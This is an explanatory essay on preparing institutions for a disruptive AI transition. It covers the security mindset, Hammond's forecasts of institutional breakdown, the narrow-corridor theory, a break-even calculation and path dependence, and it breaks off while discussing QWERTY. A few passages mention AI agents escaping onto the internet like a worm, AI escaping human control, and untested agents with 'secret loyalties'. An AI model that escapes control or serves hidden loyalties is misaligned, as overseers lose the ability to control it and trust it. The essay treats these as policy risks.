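# Preparing Institutions for a Disruptive AI Transition, Even If AI Turns Out Well

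## What the security mindset is and why it is applied to AI policy

Some writers on AI policy argue that governments should prepare for severe disruption from artificial intelligence (AI) even if they expect the technology to be safe and beneficial. In a *favourable scenario*, AI systems do broadly what people want and the long-run benefits exceed the harms. Their reason is that such a scenario could still follow a *rocky transition*, a period in which institutions, livelihoods or public order suffer serious disruption. To plan for such a period, these writers borrow the *security mindset* from computer security, the habit of asking how a system could fail or be made to fail, and of designing it to rest on as few assumptions as possible.

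Some versions of the argument are stronger than others. The economist Sam Hammond argues in *Ninety-five theses on AI* that an explosive growth in machine intelligence would probably bring down existing regimes even in the best case. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes a weaker claim. Because nobody can know AI's exact path, it argues, national security leaders should be ready to change their plans whether they are optimists or sceptics. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) applies the security mindset directly. It describes a hopeful future with a shorter working week and a universal basic income, then asks readers to suppose instead that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, has gone very badly, and to work out what could have caused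 that.

### The idea in computer security

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, popularised the term "security mindset". In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, Schneier (2008) told a story about a toy ant farm. The buyer writes an address on a card that comes in the box, and the company posts a tube of live ants to that address. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could be sent by post, while Schneier was interested that a stranger could have them sent to anyone. He argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. A student on a security course at the University of Washington described a car dealership that returned her car after a service when she gave only her surname. Most customers would be glad it was quick, but someone with a security mindset would wonder who else could collect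 the car by giving that name.

A misdirected tube of ants does little damage, and the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten found the story useful for that reason. His post *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that security people dislike any behaviour the designers did not intend, even when they cannot name a victim, because a clever attacker can combine small anomalies into a serious breach. For instance, companies that sent automatic email often used a made-up return address at donotreply.com, expecting replies to go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive replies and bounced messages, some containing bank statements and others information about military bases in Iraq. A careful company might have foreseen this by thinking through everything that could reach the address. But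 even a company that did not foresee it could have avoided the problem by refusing, as a matter of hygiene, to use an address it did not control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, built on the same contrast in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). He uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks and blocking each one. He considers it a deeper skill to remove the assumptions that an attack could exploit. For example, an ordinarily paranoid programmer who fears that an intruder will read a computer's password file encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. He could go on to hide seven keys in seven places, but an intruder who can read the disk directly will probably find them all. A better design stores no passwords. The computer puts each password through a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse,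 and stores only the result. At login, it repeats the calculation on whatever the user types and compares the two results. An intruder who reads the whole file still has no password to type in, so the design doesn't depend on the file staying secret.

One reason to rely on few assumptions is that their risks of failure compound. If a safety argument needs ten independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With two, it is about 90%. The number of assumptions is not the only thing that matters, since, as Yudkowsky concedes, two true assumptions are better than one false one. In *Security Mindset*, a short summary on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski therefore adds that each assumption should be very certain on its own and that the argument should end in a guarantee worth having.

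### From software to institutions

Schneier later took the idea beyond computers. In *The Big Idea*, an essay about his book *A Hacker's Mind*, he defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted. On this definition, people can hack any set of rules. Tax codes have vulnerabilities, called loopholes, and a whole profession looks for them. Airlines have had to rewrite their frequent-flyer schemes because some passengers flew only to collect the miles. Such repairs work tolerably well at the rate people find loopholes. Schneier worries that an AI system could find dozens or hundreds in the financial rules, and in a conference talk, *The Coming AI Hackers*, he concluded that "patching" at human speed would have to change.

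A technological shock differs from a hack in that nobody chooses its target or timing, as when thousands of firms adopt the same software and stop hiring the same kind of clerk. A discipline built around attackers may therefore not have much to offer here. Readers of Felten's post had already debated a similar question. One argued that chance, over a few billion events, produces more devious failures than any human enemy, and that good engineers design for it anyway.

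Yudkowsky thinks the presence of an enemy matters less than the search for inputs that make a system fail. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, the chance that a random input does so is about 1 in 10²³⁰⁰, and trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. But somebody who understands the program and looks for a bad input may well find one. On this account, systems break because of systematic pressure towards the rare states in which they fail, whether or not a single mind is behind it.

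In a rocky transition, institutions face a shock that nobody designed, which overloads some of them and opens gaps. Fraudsters, tax planners and hostile states then search for these gaps, as do ordinary firms that want a cheaper way to comply with a rule. Some gaps cause harm even when nobody exploits them. *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, a commentary on Hammond's list, endorses his observation that lawmakers wrote existing laws expecting imperfect enforcement. A reporting duty that people tolerate while officials catch one breach in fifty could become oppressive once software catches them all, even if the wording of the law stays the same.

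Job loss gives a fair example of what the policy equivalent of the one-way function might look like. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, examined a much-cited set of 2023 estimates of how far AI could speed up the tasks in each American occupation. If a government offers retraining only to the occupations at the top of such a list, the scheme depends on the list being right. The government could remove that assumption by supporting anyone whose earnings fall sharply, whatever the cause, although it would probably spend some of the money on people whom AI did not affect. Planners can also find hidden assumptions by rehearsing a crisis. The think tank CFG, in *AI labour shocks*, wants the European Union to stress-test its preparedness for AI-driven disruption of work, much as bank supervisors test how a bank's finances would hold up in an imagined crisis.

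The security mindset has limits when applied to policy. A programmer can attack a design thousands of times before anyone relies on it, but a legislature cannot rerun a recession to test its policies. A society also would not want to close every loophole, because, as Schneier points out, hacks are also how systems evolve. Curved hockey sticks, for example, began as a way around the rules and made the game more exciting.

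### Why it differs from pessimism

People can ask how something could fail without expecting it to fail. Yudkowsky recalls a conversation about an AI system that might improve itself overnight, with no programmer watching. The other person thought very fast improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the designer should not have to guess the speed. The system could measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a person had checked the result. This precaution would work at any speed, so even someone who still thinks fast improvement very unlikely could accept it.

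In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), Schneier himself severely criticizes imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objects mainly that this is only half of a cost-benefit calculation. It can also justify opposite policies, such as rejecting a nuclear power station because it might melt down or building one because the country might otherwise run short of power. Chorev and Predd's title resembles this kind of thinking, but they call for readiness without assuming the worst will happen.

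Yudkowsky and Schneier disagree on one point. Yudkowsky would have a designer remove a doubtful assumption without estimating how likely it is to fail, while Schneier would have the designer consider the probabilities and costs. The disagreement rarely matters in software, because a one-way function adds almost no expense. Public preparation costs money and sometimes restricts liberty, so the security mindset can help a government look for weaknesses and choose between two equally expensive designs, but it cannot determine how much to spend.

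### The pacing problem

Advance preparation matters more because technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this tendency the *pacing problem* in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) attributes the gap both to exponential advances in several technologies and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to react. In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied legal duties to a particular air pollution standard for ozone and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Enforcing the old duties unaltered after an update would have produced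 absurd results.

Not all lawyers fully accept this diagnosis. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the belief that rapid technological change calls for similarly rapid lawmaking is often wrong. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) accepts that law may come too early or too late, but objects that this complaint overlooks what law already does while people develop a technology. These objections have some force, because a general duty of care applies to a new machine the day it goes on sale, without a new statute. The ozone case suggests that the problem is worst where a rule names a particular technology, threshold or measurement, and milder where it states a general principle.

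How much the gap matters depends on the size of the change as well as its speed. *Transformative AI* means AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, estimates that the transformation of European family life, cities and states took two centuries, and suggests that AI could bring equally significant changes in less than a decade. This is conjecture, and Danzig adds that nobody can predict the consequences with much confidence. If he is roughly right, institutions would have one or two terms of government to absorb changes as large as those that earlier institutions absorbed over generations.

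### Four ways of governing a new technology

In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) classify the measures governments can take when they cannot foresee a technology's effects. They consider whether a measure takes effect before or after harm occurs, and whether it leans towards permitting or prohibiting the technology.

| Approach | Takes effect | Leans towards | Example from 2017 | Works only if |
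|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permitting | A new chemical | The data allow a usable estimate of the risk |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibiting | Modifying a flu virus to spread more easily | The benefits forgone do not outweigh the harm avoided |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibiting | A self-driving car accident | Victims can prove who caused the harm, and that party can pay |
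| Resilience | After harm | Permitting | Artificial intelligence | Society can recover from the harm |

Risk analysis estimates a danger from scientific evidence and then reduces it to an acceptable level. It suits chemicals that laboratories can test, but even then the result can depend mostly on the assumptions chosen. Estimates of the risk from dioxins and furans have differed 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence. Precaution holds a technology back until somebody has shown it to be safe. Marchant and Stevens think precaution is right for engineered viruses, whose escape could be catastrophic and irreversible, but object that elsewhere it usually ignores what people lose by going without the technology. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. It spares harmless products and compensates the injured, but someone whose lungs are damaged by carbon nanotubes might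 not develop symptoms for decades, might be unable to identify the manufacturer, or might find that the company no longer exists. Resilience is the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. It relies on tools such as monitoring, back-up systems and "kill switches", which people must install before something goes wrong.

Marchant and Stevens recommend a mixture, with more weight on precaution where likely harms are serious and irreversible. They chose resilience for AI because they judged the dangers of superintelligence "diffuse and distant" and the benefits too large to forgo. Their view of the benefits is still defensible, but the dangers are now less distant. In 2019 the best language models were barely coherent. In early 2023 they answered questions fluently but did little better than chance on hard scientific reasoning, and two years later they outscored experts with doctorates. By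 December 2026 the leading systems, working as agents, could often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The evidence governments rely on becomes outdated at the same rate. The occupational estimates that Lund and colleagues examined describe what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023, could do. When other researchers applied the same scoring method with three models from 2026, average exposure diverged 3.6-fold, but studies written to inform policy were still citing the 2023 figures.

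## The case for expecting disruption even if AI turns out well

Sam Hammond, who wrote *Ninety-five theses on AI*, makes the fullest case for expecting disruption from successful AI. He works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that generally favours faster technological progress. He was an anarchist as a teenager, but later came to believe that individual freedom depends on a government strong enough to protect it. He set out his argument in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays published by the foundation, whose title borrows Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. Hammond likes the technology, does not want to pause its development, and broadly shares the optimists' hopes for where it will lead, but he is concerned about the trade-offs on the way there.

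### The x-ray glasses

Hammond begins with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap, ordinary-looking glasses that let them see through walls and clothes. The glasses would do some good, since you might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid in time for treatment. They would also ruin privacy and much of everyday security overnight, without anyone picking a lock or hacking a device, because homes, clothes and manners all rely on people seeing only visible light.

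Society could respond in three ways. People could change their customs and get used to being seen naked. They could protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the government could ban the glasses, which would mean inspecting everyone's eyewear and punishing those who broke the rule. Hammond later said he would expect a mixture of the three.

He rules out a fourth response, in which everyone agrees not to use the glasses, because he thinks they create a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are two neighbours, and each one's situation is scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If neither wears the glasses, both get 3. If only one does, the wearer gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, they get 2 each. Whatever the other neighbour does, each is better off wearing the glasses (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). So both wear them and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3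 they would get if neither did.

The dilemma is this severe only because nobody can tell who is wearing the glasses. People who can see what their neighbours do often keep such bargains, because anyone who cheats loses the others' cooperation next time. Some uses of AI, such as running a downloaded face-recognition program at home, are similarly hard to detect. But only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful models, and they need enormous data centres, so a law or agreement about that training would be much easier to enforce.

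Most people would not misuse powerful AI, but Hammond thinks the few who do could bring restrictions on everyone. He takes this idea, the "minority rule", from the writer Nassim Taleb. Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. Similarly, if one person in a million would use AI to attack others, a country of 300 million has about 300 such people, and nobody knows in advance who they are. Hammond therefore expects shops, parks and offices to tighten security as airports did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with checks on everybody who enters.

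The comparison with peanuts is imperfect because most people can do without peanuts far more easily than they can live under constant surveillance. Societies often tolerate a steady number of deaths rather than accept strict controls, as they do with cars. Whether a minority sets the rules probably depends on how much damage one person can do. Searching everyone might be justified if a few hundred people could make a pandemic virus, but not if they only had access to a better phishing program.

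### Institutions and transaction costs

Hammond argues more generally that institutions depend on *transaction costs*, the costs of finding someone to deal with, striking a bargain and checking that they keep it. He takes the idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who used it to explain why companies exist. A company hires employees when finding, negotiating with and monitoring an outside contractor for every task would be too expensive. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond applies this to governments. People who live near a factory could in principle own the air and sell the factory's owner the right to pollute, but thousands of them would have to negotiate, so it is cheaper for the state to tax the pollution.

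If this is right, a technology that changes transaction costs should change the size and shape of government. Hammond cites a study of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, so the two economists could compare places where politicians could now monitor distant officials with places where they still could not. Easier monitoring led to more bureaucracy. This is good evidence that monitoring costs matter, although the change took most of a century.

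AI could make governments larger by letting them monitor what they couldn't before, or smaller by letting private groups provide services that once only a state could. Hammond expects liberal governments to weaken overall, partly because companies adopt AI faster and partly because constitutions restrain the state more than they restrain anyone else. For example, almost perfect lie-detection software would be of limited use to American prosecutors, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves. An employer could secretly run the same software on a recording of a job interview, and a law against it would be very hard to enforce.

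Hammond's main example is the taxi. Cities licensed taxis because passengers could not check a driver's record or easily compare prices. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft connected passengers to drivers directly, tracked journeys and collected ratings, so the licence mattered much less. According to the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Hammond calls this a regime change in miniature, in which control passed from a public commission to competing private platforms.

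The example supports his claim that software can overtake a public system before the authorities respond. It also suggests that such a change can be fairly mild. Taxi drivers and licence owners lost heavily, but cities kept functioning and many passengers got a better service. New York's regulators also kept their role, licensing ride-hailing drivers too, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles.

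### Why controllable AI would still be disruptive

AI can cause disruption without malfunctioning. Hammond's scenario for the coming decades assumes that *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, becomes easier as models grow, and that the largest models prove highly controllable. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *The Narrow Path*, he gave the example of a man who orders an AI agent to harass his former girlfriend endlessly. The agent does exactly what its user wants, and the conflict is between the two people.

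Harmless uses of AI could also cause trouble if there were enough of them. Hammond thinks AI could overwhelm public institutions the way a denial-of-service attack overwhelms a server with requests, even if nobody intended an attack. If everyone had a capable AI lawyer, people could bring far more lawsuits, many of them valid, and the courts would fall behind. People would then turn to private arbitration, as passengers turned to Uber. Drug approval could fall behind too. AI might produce promising new medicines much faster, but American law requires slow trials in human volunteers, and officials at the Food and Drug Administration cannot change that requirement by themselves.

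Hammond reasons this way in *Ninety-five theses on AI*, where he claims that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes AI more capable, would probably bring state collapse or regime change even in the best case. He also says the spread of AI agents with roughly human-level reasoning would probably be enough to destabilise most US institutions. His evidence is that farming, printing and industrialisation all brought regime changes to varying degrees.

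Hammond uses "regime change" broadly, for events ranging from new taxi rules in New York to the collapse of a state. He also says that the United States has already "refounded" itself, under Abraham Lincoln and again under Franklin Roosevelt. Lincoln's refounding involved a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, while Roosevelt's took place largely through elections, statutes and court cases. It is quite plausible that AI will force changes as large as Roosevelt's, but the claim that states will collapse needs much more evidence.

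Hammond ends his scenario in 2045, when the American government has shrunk to a shell and a private city is about to switch on a superintelligent machine, with nobody able to stop it. He concludes that the order in which dangers arrive matters. Early disruption might destroy the institutions people would need to deal with a later, more dangerous system, even if it kills nobody. This is probably the most important part of his argument for someone who expects AI to turn out well, because it means a disruptive transition could make that outcome less likely.

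### How the 2023 forecast has fared

The same essay forecasts what would happen from 2024 to 2027 if the US government hardly changed. Hammond offered this forecast as informed speculation, and most of the period it covers had passed by December 2026.

Hammond was right that science would begin to speed up, but he underestimated the technology. In 2023 he expected only "weakly agentic" systems by 2027, and companies built around teams of AI agents in the early 2030s. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (November 2026), he recalls that leading models struggled with basic arithmetic in April 2023. They now make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal, the subject's best-known prize, in an afternoon and for a few hundred dollars, and they work in large teams for weeks at a time.

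Hammond's predictions about society have done less well. He expected news organisations and Hollywood to be the first to fight AI, and copyright owners were still fighting OpenAI in court in October 2026. He also predicted that AI agents would escape onto the internet and spread like the Morris worm, which disabled many computers in 1988. His November review mentions no such worm, although models can now exploit software flaws that went unnoticed for decades and he considers the country much more vulnerable to cyberattack. He also expected governments to rush to nationalise computing power, but they did not. The United States restricted exports of its best chips and China put state money into data centres, while private companies went on building the leading American systems.

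Hammond compared the expected effect on business to the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s. This prediction was milder than it sounds, since American unemployment fell in those years. Unemployment was also low in late 2026. Hammond expected AI to upset the usual alliances in Congress between 2028 and 2031, but this change has arguably come early. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible cross-party coalitions, one of progressives and populists who want to slow AI development and one of pragmatists who want to speed up its adoption.

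The technology has therefore moved faster than Hammond expected, without the early social breakdown he described. Institutions may be sturdier than he thought, or the damage may come later than the capability. It is too early to tell, because he did not expect courts, tax collectors and regulators to be overwhelmed until 2032 to 2035.

### The narrow corridor

Hammond's later work relies on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty survives only where the state and society stay roughly balanced in power. A state that grows too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while one too weak to keep order or provide basic services is an "absent Leviathan". A country stays in the corridor between these outcomes when the state and society grow stronger together, as citizens demand more from the government and also resist it.

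*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tried to trace the paths of actual countries. Its results place Britain and the United States inside the corridor. China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, both towards state dominance, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo remains weak on both measures. These results closely match the book's account of these countries, but they only weakly support the theory, because the language models may well have learned the book's judgements from their training data.

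Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Much depends on how much of society the state can see and measure, which the political scientist James C. Scott called *legibility*. AI could watch every security camera continuously, whereas police now look at recordings only after somebody reports a crime. But citizens could use AI to create false identities or financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow.

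Greater legibility also leads to stricter enforcement of old laws, as Hammond had warned. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall a software update that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this and officers usually ignore it, but software makes the habit visible to regulators.

Automation could also concentrate power inside the government. The leaders of a ministry need the cooperation of thousands of officials, some of whom will object to an abusive order or leak it. Bullock and colleagues worry that if a single AI system did the work, a handful of people could control the whole ministry, but they also see large benefits. The US tax authority audits many poor families claiming a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its crude software to check. A more capable system could take a family's circumstances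 into account before starting an audit, and could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. The paper recommends that governments pursue such benefits safely by imagining how their institutions might fail and testing them in advance, an approach very close to the security mindset.

The corridor is a helpful picture, but nobody has measured how wide it is or how far AI would move a given country. The theory also allows for a hopeful result, in which AI strengthens the state and society at about the same rate and a country stays in balance as both become much more powerful. The danger is that one side gains power faster than the other can respond.

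### Other optimists, and some disagreements

The worry is older than AI. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technology was outgrowing the countries and political systems that had to contain it. He did not think bans would solve the problem, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. He recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence instead.

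Several people with high hopes for AI also take its risks seriously. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI could compress a century of biological research into a decade or less, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he describes the coming years as a turbulent rite of passage. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *How to be a Wise Optimist About Science and Technology* (2024) that optimists should want safety work to grow along with the power of technology. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) thinks AI might create superabundance and unprecedented freedom, but explores the possibility that it will concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions. He calls this a "tail risk", an unlikely but very damaging outcome, whereas Hammond thinks severe disruption is likely.

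In *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of Hammond's diagnosis. He expects even the best scenarios to be risky, and thinks Hammond understates how much AI will disrupt government agencies. He also agrees that giving everyone equally powerful AI would lead to oppressive controls, probably including universal surveillance of electronic devices.

They disagree more about remedies. Hammond wrote that Congress would need to pass laws at a rate not seen since Roosevelt. Mowshowitz thinks Congress can't do this, so it should get a few big things right and let the rest of the government react without it. Hammond also warned that extra layers of oversight on the government's own use of AI would make systemic failure more likely. Mowshowitz replied that having no such rules would make failure inevitable. Hammond may since have moved slightly towards Mowshowitz's position.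 In his November 2026 announcement, he warns that untested agents on government computers might have "secret loyalties" to somebody else.

Mowshowitz is the more pessimistic of the two about jobs. He expects AI mainly to replace people rather than make them more productive, and to take the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes how this could become a political problem. Falling wages would make many people insecure just as wealth and influence passed to those who control AI, and the two groups could come into conflict before institutions had adapted.

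### Testing the premises

Hammond never sets out his argument as a formal proof, but it seems to need six premises.

1. *Capable AI will spread quickly.* The capability has arrived ahead of his forecast, and it may speed up further. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson gives a roughly 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within five years. Using AI well takes longer than inventing it, however. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose fraud-detection model correctly identified sham companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department often acted late or inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

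2. *AI will change the costs on which institutions rest.* This is the best-supported premise, since telegraphs and ride-hailing apps both did so. It does not tell anyone which institutions will gain and which will lose.

3. *Voluntary restraint will not prevent the change.* This is convincing for cheap software that people can use in secret. It is much less convincing for the training of the largest models, and Hammond himself supports stricter oversight of the companies that do it.

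4. *Governments will adapt too slowly.* Here the optimists have a serious reply. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that people who predict catastrophe underestimate the institutional dynamics that have steered liberal societies past similar predictions before. *Building Political Superintelligence* adds that AI could itself make governments more effective and representatives more faithful to their voters. The historical record is less reassuring than Goldstein and Salib suggest, because it also includes the many European democracies that fell between the two world wars. But it does show that slow adaptation is not inevitable.

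5. *The mismatch will cause serious disruption.* This is the weakest link. Hammond's detailed example is the taxi trade, where the damage was limited, and the worst events in his forecast have yet to fall due. His best reply is that AI will affect courts, medicine, tax collection and employment at the same time, so that workers and officials in one field cannot rely on stability in the others.

6. *Preparing now would prevent more harm than it costs.* Hammond gives this the least attention. He says that nobody knows how the story ends, and recommends experiments and rapid feedback instead of a fixed plan. Somebody could accept all his other premises and still think that governments would prepare for the wrong thing.

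If the six premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six held would be only about 26%. They are not independent, because very fast progress would make both slow adaptation and serious disruption more likely. More importantly, a government does not need to be confident of disruption before it prepares, just as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect to have.

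### A break-even example

An invented example shows how much it matters whether planners include rocky transitions that end well. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well and a 20% chance of turning out badly. Half of the good outcomes involve a rocky transition, and all of the bad ones involve serious disruption. A government can take a measure that costs 1 and saves 5 if disruption occurs.

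An official who considers only bad outcomes calculates an expected saving of 0.2 × 5 = 1, which equals the measure's cost. But the probability of a disruptive transition that ends well is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which raises the total chance of disruption to 0.6. The expected saving is then 0.6 × 5 = 3, three times the cost.

More generally, let *g* be the chance of a favourable scenario and *r* the share of favourable scenarios that are rocky. If the measure saves *B* in a bad outcome and *R* in a rocky favourable one, the expected saving is (1 − *g*)*B* + *grR*. The table changes one assumption at a time.

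| Assumption | Saving if only bad outcomes count | Saving if all disruption counts |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| The chance of a favourable scenario is 95% | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| Only a tenth of favourable scenarios are rocky | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| The measure saves only 1 in a rocky favourable scenario | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| The measure works only a third of the time | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| The measure saves 100 in a bad outcome | 20 | 22 |

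Someone who expects AI to turn out well after a disruptive transition has almost as much reason to prepare as a pessimist does. If the chance of a favourable scenario rises from 80% to 95%, the expected saving from preparing falls by only about an eighth for an official who counts all disruption, compared with three quarters for one who counts only bad outcomes.

The result depends heavily on how many favourable scenarios are rocky and on whether the same measure helps in the rocky ones. Faster courts might help with a flood of lawsuits but do nothing about an AI system that has escaped human control. Rocky transitions matter little to the case for measures that could prevent a catastrophe, since that possibility alone may justify them.

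The example also assumes that the measure does no harm if the transition is smooth, which has a 40% chance of happening. Suppose instead that it delayed benefits worth 5 in that case. The expected loss would be 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the measure would be back to breaking even. A rule that held back useful medicines could easily do that much harm, whereas extra judges would cost little more than their salaries if the lawsuits never came.

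## How early choices shape what comes later

Some choices about how to prepare for AI change which choices people can make later, an effect left out when a measure's cost is weighed only against the harm it might prevent. The laws, institutions, distribution of power and technical standards in place when rapid change begins are its *initial conditions*. Writers who want governments to set them early usually assume *path dependence*, meaning that early steps in a process, even small ones, affect how it later turns out. If AI policy is path dependent, a government that waits for disruption to become obvious will have fewer options, and those left will be harder to carry out. If it isn't, waiting does little harm and lets the government learn more first.

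### How a head start can last

George Stephenson, who built some of Britain's first modern railways, set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that width on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually preferred a wider track. Even so, the economic historian Douglas Puffert writes in *Path Dependence* that over half the world's railway routes use Stephenson's width, including some that carry trains at 300 kilometres an hour.

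A technical standard can persist after all the original equipment built to it is gone. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the Stanford economic historian Paul David (1985) named three conditions that could explain why. First, the parts of a system have to fit one another, so a railway replacing worn-out wheels must match its old track. Second, the system becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so a new railway line uses the same gauge as its neighbours. Third, switching means abandoning investments that people cannot recover, such as a typist's years of practice.

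Economists call the gain from wider adoption *increasing returns*. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to use. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone uses it. A dog running into the road at the right moment might decide which side wins, and that side need not be the better one.

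Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, developed this into a model of two competing technologies, A and B. In Puffert's numerical version, half the buyers prefer each. A buyer gets 10 from the preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the one chosen. Someone who prefers B will therefore buy A once 8 + 0.1*a* exceeds 10 + 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers already sold, which happens when A leads by more than 20 sales. From then on everybody buys A. Because buyers arrive in random order, nobody can predict which technology will gain such a lead first.

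Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that early choices shape later ones at least as much in politics as in markets. An unhappy customer can go to another shop, but a law binds even those who dislike it. People learn skills, start firms and form associations that make sense only under the existing rules, which gives them a reason to defend those rules. Officials can also use their authority to rewrite the rules in their own favour, so a slight advantage in power may grow. The associations can last a long time. Pierson cites a count of 40 very large American voluntary groups founded before 1900, of which 19 kept a membership of roughly 1% of the population for at least five decades.

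American health insurance shows how this can happen without anyone planning it. During the Second World War, the US government controlled wages but let firms offer better benefits, so employers short of workers offered health insurance (Page, 2006, *Path Dependence*). Unions and workers came to expect it, and a health-care system developed that catered to firms instead of individuals. Most working-age Americans still get their insurance through an employer.

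### The Pólya urn

The *Pólya urn* is a simple mathematical model of such a process. Put one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Draw one at random, return it with another ball of the same colour, and repeat.

The expected final share of red balls always equals the current share. Suppose the urn holds *n* balls and a share *p* of them are red. The next draw adds a red ball with probability *p*, so the expected number of red balls becomes *pn* + *p*, or *p*(*n* + 1), out of *n* + 1 balls. The expected share is still *p*, and the same reasoning applies to every later draw. A draw therefore changes the expected final share by the same amount as it changes the current share.

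| Draw | Balls beforehand, half of them red | Expected final share after drawing red | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2/3, or 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 11th | 12 | 7/13, or 0.538 | 0.038 |
| 101st | 102 | 52/103, or 0.505 | 0.005 |
| 1,001st | 1,002 | 502/1,003, or 0.5005 | 0.0005 |

Drawing red first moves the expected share of red from 0.50 to 0.67, and drawing blue first moves it to 0.33. If the colours are tied after 100 draws, the next draw moves it only about a thirty-fourth as much. But even when the first draw is red, blue ends up with the majority in a quarter of runs.

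The urn is not evidence that laws behave this way, because the persistence it illustrates is built into its rule for adding balls. If you instead return each ball with another of the opposite colour, the share drifts back to one half whatever you drew first. A law that provokes a backlash may work more like this second urn. Page distinguishes history that affects the next step from history that affects the final result. The California gold strike, for example, affected which parts of the American West people settled first, but settlers would probably have reached California eventually without it.

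Page also points out that the order of draws doesn't affect what a Pólya urn ends up containing. Ten reds followed by ten blues leave the same contents as the reverse. But order often matters in politics. A country that writes its liability law before its first serious accident could easily write a different law than it would in the month after one.

### The keyboard dispute

David's own example was the QWERTY keyboard, designed in the early 1870s partly to stop the metal arms of an early typewriter from jamming. Later machines did not have this problem, but by then typists had learned to touch-type on QWERTY. Offices therefore bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. David concluded that the industry had standardised too soon on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout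 paid for itself within ten days.

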